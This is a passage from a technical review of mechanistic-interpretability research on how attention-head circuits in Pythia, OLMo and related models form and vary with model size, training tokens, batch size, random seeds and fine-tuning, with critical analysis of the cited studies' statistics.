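They chose these tasks partly because small models can do them. At each checkpoint of the six sizes from 70M to 2.8B, they scored every connection between components with EAP-IG, the fast approximation of patching that Li and Subramani also used. They then searched for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the whole model's performance. They tested only behaviour in the 6.9B and 12B models.

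All the models except the smallest reached about the same final performance on each task. They also learned the tasks after similar amounts of text, and beyond some size, larger models did not learn faster. On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the two largest were about as slow as the 160M model.

The heads behind these abilities appeared at similar points in training. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and successor heads formed at around the same time. Name-mover heads and copy-suppression heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or while the model learned IOI. Name-mover heads copy the right name, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a word that occurs in the prompt and that earlier layers already favour. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads work against the right answer, but in Pythia they help, because they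 mostly suppress the wrong name.

Individual heads did not keep their roles during training, although performance stayed level throughout. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost its successor behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer was gaining it.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm for IOI changed along with the heads. Working backwards from the answer, they measured how much of the direct effect on it came from name-mover and copy-suppression heads, how much of the name-movers' input came from S-inhibition heads, and how much of the S-inhibition heads' input came from induction and duplicate-token heads. They repeated this across checkpoints in the models from 160M to 2.8B, leaving out the 70M model because it doesn't learn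 the task. The shares were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly affect the answer. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the circuit's overall plan is stable, at least for the steps that the three measures cover. The last measure is looser than the other two because it counts any relevant head that scores above average as either a duplicate-token head or an induction head. If induction heads replaced duplicate-token heads, the score wouldn't change. Unlike the larger models' circuits, the 160M model's circuit has no duplicate-token heads. A high score at every size therefore shows that some head detects the repeated name, but the 160M model may detect it differently from the larger ones.

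Circuit size is less consistent, with larger models needing more components. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and for subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to pass the usual 5% test, so only greater-than does. The averages also cover all checkpoints, including early ones where the model couldn't yet do the task, so a circuit means little. The search threshold can affect the count too, since a larger model may spread the same work over more heads. Tigges and colleagues favour this last reading, describing the roles as diffusing over more heads as models grow.

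They also found that the components in a circuit changed less from checkpoint to checkpoint in larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues, however, found that circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped less as Pythia models grew. The two results are compatible because the first concerns whole components over time and the second concerns connections at the end of training. Neither can safely be summarized as showing that larger models have more stable circuits.

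Tigges and colleagues studied one model family and a few simple tasks, and they expect that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of algorithms. Later papers have been less careful about these limits. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites the study and three others for the statement that similar circuits recur "across models and scales". Tigges and colleagues showed recurrence across sizes within one family, Pythia, over a 17-fold range for the IOI algorithm.

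### Tokens, steps or the learning-rate schedule

At step $s$, every Pythia model has seen about $2.1s$ million tokens and is at the same point in its learning-rate schedule. The warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate climbs to its peak, is also the same length at every size. If it took up 1% of the run, a common choice, it would end at step 1,430, after 3 billion tokens, in the middle of the period when name-mover heads form. Components appear after similar numbers of tokens across sizes, but the number of steps or the schedule could equally explain this. These explanations lead to different predictions for a model with another batch size, and Pythia alone can't separate them.

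Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, did separate the first two. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 1 billion tokens each, varying the number of sequences per batch, $B$, and the number of tokens per sequence, $C$. For each model they took the point at which its best head's prefix-matching score began to climb steeply. Adding six Pythia models, they fitted the number of training steps at which this happens:

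$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

The number of tokens seen by the time induction heads form is $N = U \times B \times C$, which gives $N = e^{13.26} B^{0.63} C^{0.38}$. The exponents are negative in $U$ and positive in $N$, so with a larger batch, induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens. The table applies the formula to three settings.

| Sequences × tokens per sequence | Predicted steps | Predicted tokens |
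|---|---|---|
| 16 × 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 × 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 × 2,048 (Pythia) | 390 | 820 million |

From the first row to the second, the number of steps falls by nearly three quarters while the number of tokens rises ninefold, so neither count alone measures training progress. The formula closely predicted the observed token counts (correlation 0.986), and for six of the settings, results were similar across three seeds.

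The Pythia prediction is lower than the usual figure of about 2 billion tokens, probably because it marks the point where scores start to rise, while other researchers use the point where scores are already high. Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so model sizes whose heads form between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens appear to form them at the same time.

Under the formula, Pythia's shared timing depends on its shared batch size. Developers normally use smaller batches for smaller models. Biderman and colleagues instead gave their models below 1 billion parameters batches four to eight times the standard size, so that every model would use the same batch size. With standard batches, the formula predicts that the small models would have formed induction heads 2.4 to 3.7 times earlier, measured in tokens. A researcher comparing such models could have concluded that increasing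 model size delays induction heads, when only the difference in batch size had caused the delay.

Model size itself had no significant effect on the timing, but the test doesn't rule one out. The 95% interval still allows a tenfold larger model to form induction heads a quarter earlier or a third later. Aoyama and colleagues describe the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters as more than three orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 140. All their models above 350 million parameters come from Pythia, where the learning rate falls as size rises. If larger models form these heads faster at a given learning rate, and a lower rate delays the heads, the two effects could cancel. The learning rate might also explain why the 6.9B and 12B models were slow to learn IOI, since they have the lowest rate in the series, but nobody seems to have checked this.

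Warm-up length is also partly confounded with batch size. Aoyama and colleagues used 1% of every run for warm-up, so it always covered 10 million tokens but shrank from about 610 steps to 19 as the batch grew from 16 sequences to 512. Because the warm-up was constant in tokens, it can't explain the ninefold shift in the number of tokens at which induction heads formed. But it may partly explain why runs with fewer warm-up steps formed induction heads in fewer steps.

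EleutherAI's two public versions of Pythia allow a further test. The first version used batches of 4 million tokens for the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models, and the team retrained the series with uniform batches in 2023. Comparing models of the same size across versions would show whether when a mechanism appears depends on the number of training tokens, the number of steps or something in between. The first version lacks the checkpoints needed to watch induction heads form, but it would work for mechanisms that appear later.

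All Pythia models train on the same data, and training data affects whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of real text, but controlled how often a token recurs in a sequence and how often the same token then follows it. Across 60 models, induction heads failed to form if either number was too low. If the same follower appeared only 10% of the time, they did not form however often the token recurred. They also did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Pythia models may therefore develop mechanisms at similar points in training largely because they share the same text, as Tigges and colleagues suggest. They cite a theory that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them, and this order is the same for every Pythia model.

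A comparison at one size supports this. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) scored heads by how much more they attend to the induction target than to other positions. Pythia 1B had three heads above a ratio of 50 by 6 billion tokens. OLMo 1B, a model from the research institute Ai2 trained with about as many tokens per step, had fewer than three at 10 billion tokens and reached three by 23 billion, the next checkpoint Xu examined. Size can't explain this gap, but the models differ in both training text and architecture. Xu acknowledges later in the paper that the comparison doesn't separate the two, although the introduction presents it as isolating the training text.

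### Mechanisms that change after they form

Induction heads form abruptly. Olsson and colleagues saw a bump in the training loss when the heads formed, along with a sudden increase in how much earlier text improved the model's predictions. Later work shows that the set of heads that act as induction heads and their importance both keep changing afterward.

Xu tracked this turnover in three models. In Pythia 1B, the overlap between the heads that first passed the induction test and those that passed it at the end was 0.33. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model from Ai2, the overlap was 0.29, and the ratios of its two strongest early heads fell from above 150 to 3 or less. The final circuits have only three or four heads, so one head can change the overlap substantially, but the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for every threshold Xu tried. Some of the heads that lost the induction pattern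 became attention sinks, which attend to the first token of a text regardless of content, and ablating them no longer mattered. Others became duplicate-token heads and stayed important to the task.

Attention patterns also don't reliably show when a head starts to matter. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) ablated the heads in OLMo 1B that would later become attention sinks, using a checkpoint at 2 billion tokens. These heads hardly attended to the first token yet, but removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations relative to matched controls. In Pythia at step 512, by contrast, some heads had the pattern but no measurable function. Timings based on attention scores, including most of those for induction heads, may therefore differ from timings based on ablation.

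A larger change concerns few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". To find these heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples, then inserted that average into prompts with shuffled example answers. A head scores highly if inserting its average output raises the probability of the right answer.

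In every Pythia model, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many function-vector heads had scored highly on induction earlier in training and then lost that behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They suspect that learning induction is a step towards learning the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may perform several functions at once, so their induction scores fall as other functions take up more of their attention. It is hard to explain on the second account why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does so much damage.

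Induction heads and function-vector heads also differ in how their importance changes with model size. Heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other, so Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. In the 70M model, removing either kind had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it far more. Both kinds are present in the smallest and largest models, and induction scores barely change with size, but the large models no longer rely on induction heads for the task.

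Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion by measuring the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. By that measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. A claim that induction heads drive "in-context learning" at every size could therefore be roughly right if the phrase refers to this drop in loss, but wrong under the other meaning.

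Pythia's checkpoints rule out early stopping as an explanation for the trend in few-shot learning, because the 70M model, whose function-vector heads are weak, trained for another 127,000 steps after such heads appear in the series. Head size is harder to rule out. Pythia 1B and 1.4B, with heads of 256 and 128 dimensions, had the strongest function-vector heads, and the 2.8B model, with 80-dimensional heads, was the only one in which adding a function vector didn't restore most of the lost accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt note this pattern. All four GPT-2 sizes have 64-dimensional heads, so a widening gap between the two kinds of head within that family would be better evidence for an effect of model size.

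In-context learning can also disappear during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on synthetic data that the models could predict either from examples in the prompt or from associations stored in their weights. In-context learning appeared first, but the models later relied on stored associations instead, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

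Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a two-layer version. Each prompt shows two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character to label, which always belongs to the same class as one of the first two. Because the labels are fixed throughout training, the model can also memorise them. To see which strategy it used, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. A model that learns from context gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. Early in training, the model gave the swapped label. By the end it gave the memorised one, although it could do so only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt.

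The second layer hardly changed during this switch. When the researchers replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the models behaved almost exactly as before. The first layer did change. Its heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position, so the second-layer heads received different information and used it to find the memorised label. The second-layer heads had become part of a different mechanism while doing nearly the same computation, so a researcher who matched them across two models by their weights would miss the difference.

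Fading hasn't shown up in Pythia, where few-shot accuracy kept rising to the end of training at every size that Yin and Steinhardt tested. In the synthetic task, fading also depended on the data, and in-context learning persisted when the researchers made the character to be labelled an exact copy of one in the prompt instead of a different drawing of it. But if some mechanism does fade with long training, then in a series whose models all train on the same number of tokens, it might fade first in the small models, which train on the most text per parameter. The ability would then appear to emerge only in the large models, even though the small ones had it earlier in training.

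### Why final checkpoints mix size with training stage

If developers stop training models of different sizes at different points, a comparison of the finished models compares different stages of development. This would happen if someone retrained Pythia under the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule and mechanisms formed when Yin and Steinhardt observed them forming, with induction heads at 2 billion tokens and function-vector heads at 34 billion.

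| Model | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Induction heads? | Function-vector heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1.4 billion | Not yet | Not yet |
| 160M | 3.2 billion | Yes | Not yet |
| 1.4B | 28 billion | Yes | Not yet |
| 2.8B | 56 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 12B | 240 billion | Yes | Yes |

Anyone who looked only at the finished models would find that function-vector heads emerge between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. In the real series, they appear at every size, although they are very weak in the smallest model. Changing the batch size too would shift the timing somewhat, but probably not enough to remove the pattern.

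Comparing models at equal token counts avoids this error but allows a subtler one, because two models can pass through the same stages at different speeds. Biderman and colleagues found an example in arithmetic. After step 65,000, the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on problems whose terms are common in the training text, while the smaller models largely never did. The sizes would have looked alike in this respect at step 50,000, but they look quite different at step 143,000.

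Single checkpoints are also noisy, at least for small models. In *LensLapse*, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) tracked Pythia-70M's prediction after "The capital of Japan is the city of" through 38 checkpoints. "Tokyo" first became the top answer at step 8,000, but it lost that place for most of steps 12,000 to 56,000 and led at only 10 checkpoints. Only the 160M model, the largest of the three they tracked, correctly answered a similar prompt whose answer is "Paris", and the probability of "Paris" later declined. Depending on the checkpoint, a search for the circuit behind either fact might find a working mechanism or nothing. Running the search at several neighbouring checkpoints would guard against this.

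### Evidence from OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Ai2's newer series allow this kind of study over much longer training runs. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), OLMo 2 1B has 267 public checkpoints and trained on 4 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Pythia. Coverage of early training is thinner, because the checkpoints Ai2 has released for this model at 1,000-step intervals are about 2 billion tokens apart, and induction heads could form before the first one.

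*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses those early checkpoints, along with 20 from Olmo 3 7B that run to about 10 trillion tokens. It relies mainly on probes, simple classifiers that test whether a layer's activations contain some piece of information. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so this work provides little evidence about whether a circuit persists.

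An appendix to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares the order in which parts of one circuit appear during training in OLMo 2 1B and 7B. Thirty prompts contained two labels used twice each, and another thirty contained four labels used once each. Both models could copy a repeated label at their first checkpoint, which came after 21 billion tokens for the 1B model and 42 billion for the 7B. At that checkpoint, ablating sixteen duplicate-token heads in the 1B model broke this copying.

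The later steps depended heavily on model size. A mature model usually gives no label when each label in the prompt has appeared only once. The 1B model still gave one on 60% of such prompts at 315 billion tokens, and on 13% at 839 billion. The 7B model's rate was already 17% at its first checkpoint, 42 billion tokens. The last step, retrieving a label by the class it belongs to, appeared in the 7B model by 630 billion tokens but never appeared in the 1B model.

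The larger model learned to withhold labels after at most about an eighth as much text. The 7B model also had twice as many tokens per step, but in the formula for induction heads, a larger batch increases the number of tokens needed for the heads to form. Batch size is therefore an unlikely explanation unless this mechanism behaves differently. Thirty prompts leave a wide margin of error, but not wide enough to explain the gap between 60% and 17%. Other settings may differ between the two runs, but size is the most likely cause.

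This may also explain why Tigges and colleagues saw so little difference in timing. They chose tasks that even small models can do, and those tasks may rely on mechanisms that form at about the same time in models of any size. If a mechanism is near the limit of what the smaller model can learn, comparing the models at 100 billion tokens, at 1 trillion and at the end of training could give three different results.

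## How much mechanisms vary between random seeds

Ai2's 1B and 7B models differ in how soon they learn to withhold a label, but the comparison uses only one training run of each size, as most comparisons between sizes do. A new random seed changes a model's starting weights and usually the order of its training text. If Ai2 had trained the 1B model again with another seed, it might have learned this much earlier or later. A gap between two sizes is weak evidence that size matters until researchers know how much runs of the same size vary.

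### Judging a gap against the spread between runs

Suppose a mechanism scores 0.40 in one run of a small model and 0.50 in one run of a large model. If scores for runs of the same size have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The table compares the 0.10 gap with this spread for two invented values of $\sigma$, assuming normally distributed scores.

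| Spread between runs ($\sigma$) | Spread of the difference | Gap as a multiple of that spread | Chance that two runs of one size differ this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.028 | 3.5 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.10 | 0.141 | 0.7 | about 1 in 2 |

The gap is good evidence that the two sizes differ with the small spread, but with the large one, retraining the small model would produce a gap this big about half the time. Training $k$ models of each size and comparing the averages reduces the spread of the difference to $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. Ten runs per size would reduce it from 0.141 to 0.045, making the same gap fairly convincing evidence that the sizes differ. Researchers also need several runs to estimate $\sigma$. An estimate from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, and one from three runs by about half.

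A standard deviation can mislead if the runs fall into clusters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, taught small transformers to add, using hundreds of seeds at each size, and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes, some runs did well and others failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. On a similar counting task, the researchers could pick one seed whose scores rose smoothly with size and another whose scores jumped at a particular size.

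Suppose a mechanism forms in 30% of small models and 90% of large ones, depending on the random seed. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 63% chance (0.7 × 0.9) of finding it only in the large model, and might conclude that small models can't support it. The chance of finding it only in the small model is 3%.

### Ten runs at each of five sizes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the runs needed to measure this spread. The team trained nine new Pythia models at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), so each size has ten runs including the original. Each seed changes the starting weights and the batches. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so models with different seeds see different sequences made from the same documents. Researchers can therefore use these runs to measure the joint effect of starting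 weights and batches, but not to separate the two.

Training went through similar phases in nearly all the runs. At every size, performance rose above chance around step 1,000, and most learning happened by step 10,000. Accuracy then dropped temporarily at every size except 410M. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. At 160M, the runs changed state at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, and the spread between seeds was at most 1,600 steps. The 410M runs varied much more, with spreads of over 20,000 steps for the first three changes.

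The models' answers varied more than these phases suggest. To compare two runs on multiple-choice questions, the team used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the runs agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Agreement with the original run peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, perhaps because all the models began with the same wrong answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If answers are spread evenly over four options, $p_e$ is 0.25 and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5% of questions. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore disagree on more than a third of them.

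Two of the ten 410M runs were outliers. Their training loss spiked, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average on tasks the models could do. Their weights started behaving in unusual ways long before their accuracy dropped. A researcher whose only 410M model was one of these two could easily report that some mechanism weakens between 160M and 410M.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified when each of ten runs at each of the same sizes first solved a given prompt. They did not look for circuits. On a prompt that required repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at 160M and at 410M. The successful runs learned the task at widely varying points, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

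Baherwani and colleagues also took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved a prompt and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, so much of the variation seems to come from when particular heads learn to attend to the right tokens. Their search assumes that a model never loses an ability after gaining it. They checked this for their prompts, but it doesn't hold for every prompt. Okada and colleagues saw Pythia-70M lose the answer "Tokyo" for most of a long stretch of training.

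### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M) to study 1-back heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. These are the previous-token heads on which standard induction heads depend. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is

$$\frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1},$$

where $a_i$ is the share of its attention that the head gives from token $i$ to the token before it. The sum starts at 2 because the first token has nothing before it. Trott averaged this score over sentences from ten short stories at 16 checkpoints, and took the highest-scoring head in each model.

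In every run, the highest score began to climb at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs at all four sizes explained 95% of the variance. The curves of two runs had an average correlation of 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they were not. Some of this similarity is unsurprising, because any two curves that start near zero, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, which could hide differences in timing.

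The position of these heads varied much more. In the 14M model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Their positions showed little consistency across model sizes, apart from some tendency for scores to peak in the middle layers.

Larger models started earlier, climbed more steeply and reached higher peaks. With nine runs per size, all three trends were statistically significant, so the spread between seeds probably doesn't explain them. But the peak is a maximum over heads, and larger models have more heads, which inflates it. Trott does not correct for this. The 14M model has 24 heads and the 410M model has 384. If every head's score were an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the expected maximum would be about one standard deviation higher in the larger model.

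We can roughly estimate that standard deviation from *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025), which measured a similar score in the original 14M run. A head at 0.76 was 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation in that run can't be much more than 0.2. In Trott's regression, the peak rises by 0.07 per unit of log parameters, or 0.10 from 14M to 410M if the logarithm is to base 10. The number of heads could therefore explain the whole increase. It may explain less, since real scores aren't normal draws (a few heads specialise and most don't) and can't exceed 1. Comparing the same top fraction of heads at each size, say the top 4%, would largely show how much it explains. The trends in onset and slope need the same check because Trott measured them on the same maximum.

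The scores also describe attention only. Trott did not ablate the heads, and acknowledges that their role in the models' predictions is untested.

### Why a head's position changes

Rivière and Trott also found that heads that help with ambiguous words develop at similar times across seeds but in different positions. In "the marinated lamb" and "the friendly lamb", the adjective shows whether "lamb" means meat or an animal. They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the adjective, and tested how well distances between the model's vectors for the word matched people's ratings of how related its two uses were. Across nine seeds of Pythia-14M, both this match and the heads' attention changed most sharply at about the same steps. For attention, these were between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in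 the rest.

This is only partly independent of the 1-back result, because the adjective always came directly before the noun. When the researchers inserted a phrase between them, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in the original 14M run attended to "of" instead. Another still attended to the adjective, so not all the heads the study found were 1-back heads.

The paper also compares model sizes, using only the original run of each. Heads in the 410M model were more robust to changes in the sentence, and ablating heads did about 30 times as much damage in the 14M model as in the 410M model. Variation between seeds could affect both results. The ablations removed up to two of 24 heads in the small model but six of 384 in the large one, which could explain much of the difference in damage.

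PolyPythias can't show whether heads move because of the starting weights or the training text. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating these causes in *What Survives the Reset*. They trained a 127-million-parameter model three times from the same random weights in all its layers, changing only the embeddings, the tokenizer and the order of the data. Twelve heads passed the test for induction heads in at least one run, but none passed in more than one. So identical starting weights in the layers were not enough to determine where these heads form.

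When the layers came from a model already trained on English, the average overlap between the induction heads of two runs rose from 0.00 to 0.83, and the heads common to all three runs were exactly those of the earlier model. Fittschen and colleagues had replaced the tokenizer and embeddings before the second round of training, so the heads must have survived in the layers. This strengthens the case that Llama 3.2 1B inherited the universal heads it shares with Llama 3.1 8B.

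### Equal accuracy with different numbers of heads

Seeds can also change how many heads a task needs. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied indirect object identification (IOI) in the ten Pythia-160M training runs. They gave each model pairs of prompts with different answers and copied the outputs of chosen heads at the last token from one prompt to the other. A set of heads counts as sufficient if copying its outputs makes the model prefer the answer to the prompt they came from on more than 90% of pairs.

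All ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate, but the smallest sufficient set they found varied from one head to five.

| Heads in the smallest sufficient set | Number of Pythia-160M runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

The 90% cutoff exaggerates some of these differences, since a head that succeeds on 91% of pairs counts as sufficient by itself and one that succeeds on 89% does not. But the best single head succeeded on 99.4% of pairs in one run and 23.6% in another, a large difference under any cutoff. Some of the variation may come from when training stopped. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, the smallest set they found changed size twelve times after step 20,000 while accuracy stayed at 94% or above, so the final counts could differ between seeds without any lasting difference between the runs.

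This spread helps check claims about circuit size. In three tuned models from one family, He and colleagues found that recalling a country's capital takes three heads at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion and three at 3 billion. A difference of one head is well within the range of one to five they saw for IOI at a single size, so scale isn't needed to explain it. Tigges and colleagues also used one run per size when they found that IOI circuits contain more components in larger Pythia models. They counted components differently, so that range doesn't apply directly, but their trend needs a similar check.

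Some groups of seeds vary less. In five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differ only in seed, the smallest set always had two heads, while in OpenAI's GPT-2 small it had three. The difference could come from the training recipe, because the five models share one that differs from OpenAI's. But with only one OpenAI run, we can't tell whether three heads is typical of that recipe.

### A stability score for every attention head

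The studies of particular heads could have picked unusually stable or unstable ones. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, scored every head in 26 configurations of small transformers. They trained 24 of these configurations 50 times each, covering every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLP blocks or none, and Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. The other two were GPT-2 small with each optimiser, trained five times each.

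The score matches heads by what they attend to, not by their numbers:

1. Take head $i$ in run $m$ and head $j$ in the same layer of run $n$. For each prompt $p$, turn each head's table of attention weights into one long vector and compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
2. Average the similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head $j$ in that layer of run $n$, and keep the highest average.
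4. Average the result over all the other runs.

In one formula, with $N$ runs and a set of prompts $P$,

$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_j\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\!\big(A_i^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\big).$$

A score of 1 means that every other run has a head in that layer with the same attention pattern.

In the model with 8 layers of 8 heads and MLP blocks, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Scores also dipped in the middle layers of the other deep models. Allowing matches between heads in any layers raised the scores slightly, but most of the best matches were still at the same depth. Heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often, which fits the movement between layers 3 and 4 in Pythia-14M.

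It is hard to tell how much instability a similarity of 0.70 indicates, because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have a similarity above zero, and taking the best of several matches raises it further. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the same layer resemble each other more in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. In a layer of near-identical heads, every head has a good match in another run, whatever its role. The dip in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect the greater variety of heads there. Measuring a chance level for each layer would show how much of the dip remains after accounting for this.

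The gap between the most and least stable layers widened as models got deeper. The comparison from 2 to 8 layers is reasonably clean, because the width, training text and learning rate stayed the same. GPT-2 small fits this comparison poorly because it is wider and has a different tokenizer. Bali and colleagues also trained it on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, while the smaller models got 2 billion tokens from C4, another web corpus. If GPT-2 small's heads are less stable than those of an 8-layer model, any of these differences could be responsible.

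AdamW made heads clearly more stable across seeds in the deeper models and in all the models without MLP blocks, with almost no effect on prediction error. Unlike the Adam runs, the AdamW runs used weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large. Bali and colleagues suspect that this growth causes some of the instability, since layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. In GPT-2 small, the AdamW runs also had twice the learning rate of the Adam runs, so the 8-layer models are better evidence, because only the optimiser and its weight decay changed. Two laboratories could therefore train models that perform about equally well but differ in how reproducible their heads are.

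Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it, which might explain how models with different heads produce similar outputs. But the researchers measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Chance may also have raised the CKA scores, since the researchers used only 100 prompts and most of the models have a width of 512.

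### What seeds preserve, and at what sizes

Function, one of Trott's five axes, is largely consistent across seeds, at least above the smallest sizes. Models that can do a task generally develop heads of the expected kind, but the number of heads involved varies. Developmental timing is also consistent for simple components such as 1-back heads, and Aoyama and colleagues found similarly consistent timing for induction heads across three seeds. Timing is less consistent for the ability to solve a particular prompt, which Baherwani and colleagues saw appear at very different points in training.

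Position is only roughly consistent across seeds. The same kind of head tends to form at a similar depth, but it may be in a different layer and is even less likely to have the same head number. Relation and configuration remain mostly untested, because these studies compared attention patterns, accuracy and sets of heads, but did not trace how the heads connect or directly compare their weights.

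All of this evidence comes from small models. The largest model with repeated runs has 410 million parameters, and the detailed work on IOI only covers models up to 160 million. Other groups of models with independent seeds exist, including DataDecide and Delphi, which *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) used to study uncertainty in predictions. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but the models' developers had not released the checkpoints.

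It isn't clear whether the spread between seeds grows or shrinks with model size. Zhao, Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquired abilities more reliably. But Bali and colleagues found more instability in deeper models, and the 410M runs of PolyPythias were the least regular of the five sizes. The spread among 160M models is therefore a poor guide to how much two training runs of the same 70-billion-parameter model would differ.

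## Base models compared with their tuned versions

Comparing a base model with its tuned version controls for the pretraining seed. Tuning starts from the base model's final weights, so the two models share an architecture, size, pretraining run and random initialization. Each attention head in the tuned model started as the head in the same position in the base model, so researchers can compare, for example, head 3 of layer 18 in both. They can't match heads by position this way in independently trained models.

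Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows how much difference tuning makes at one size. Claims that a mechanism persists with scale often don't control for tuning, because many of the best-understood mechanisms come from small base models, while most large models in use are tuned.

### What still differs within a pair

Tuning usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer the better of two answers. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check. Each stage adds new text and a new objective, so "tuned" refers to several changes at once.

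The two models are also suited to different prompts. A tuned model normally takes prompts in a chat format, in which special tokens mark whose turn it is, while a base model has seen little or none of that format. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, showed that this difference can badly distort a comparison. They tested six base models and their tuned versions on multiple-choice questions, with and without a cue such as "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong. A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option when the cue is present.

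In plain text, which both versions can read, tuning significantly lowered caving in four of the six models and raised it in one, OLMo 2, from 33% to 43%. In chat format, tuning seemed to increase caving in four models, but four of the base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. The increase disappeared or reversed in plain text for three of the four models that had shown it.

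A researcher who uses chat-format prompts to search for circuits could mistake the base model's unfamiliarity with the format for a missing circuit, and conclude that tuning created the circuit.

### Early evidence that circuits survive tuning

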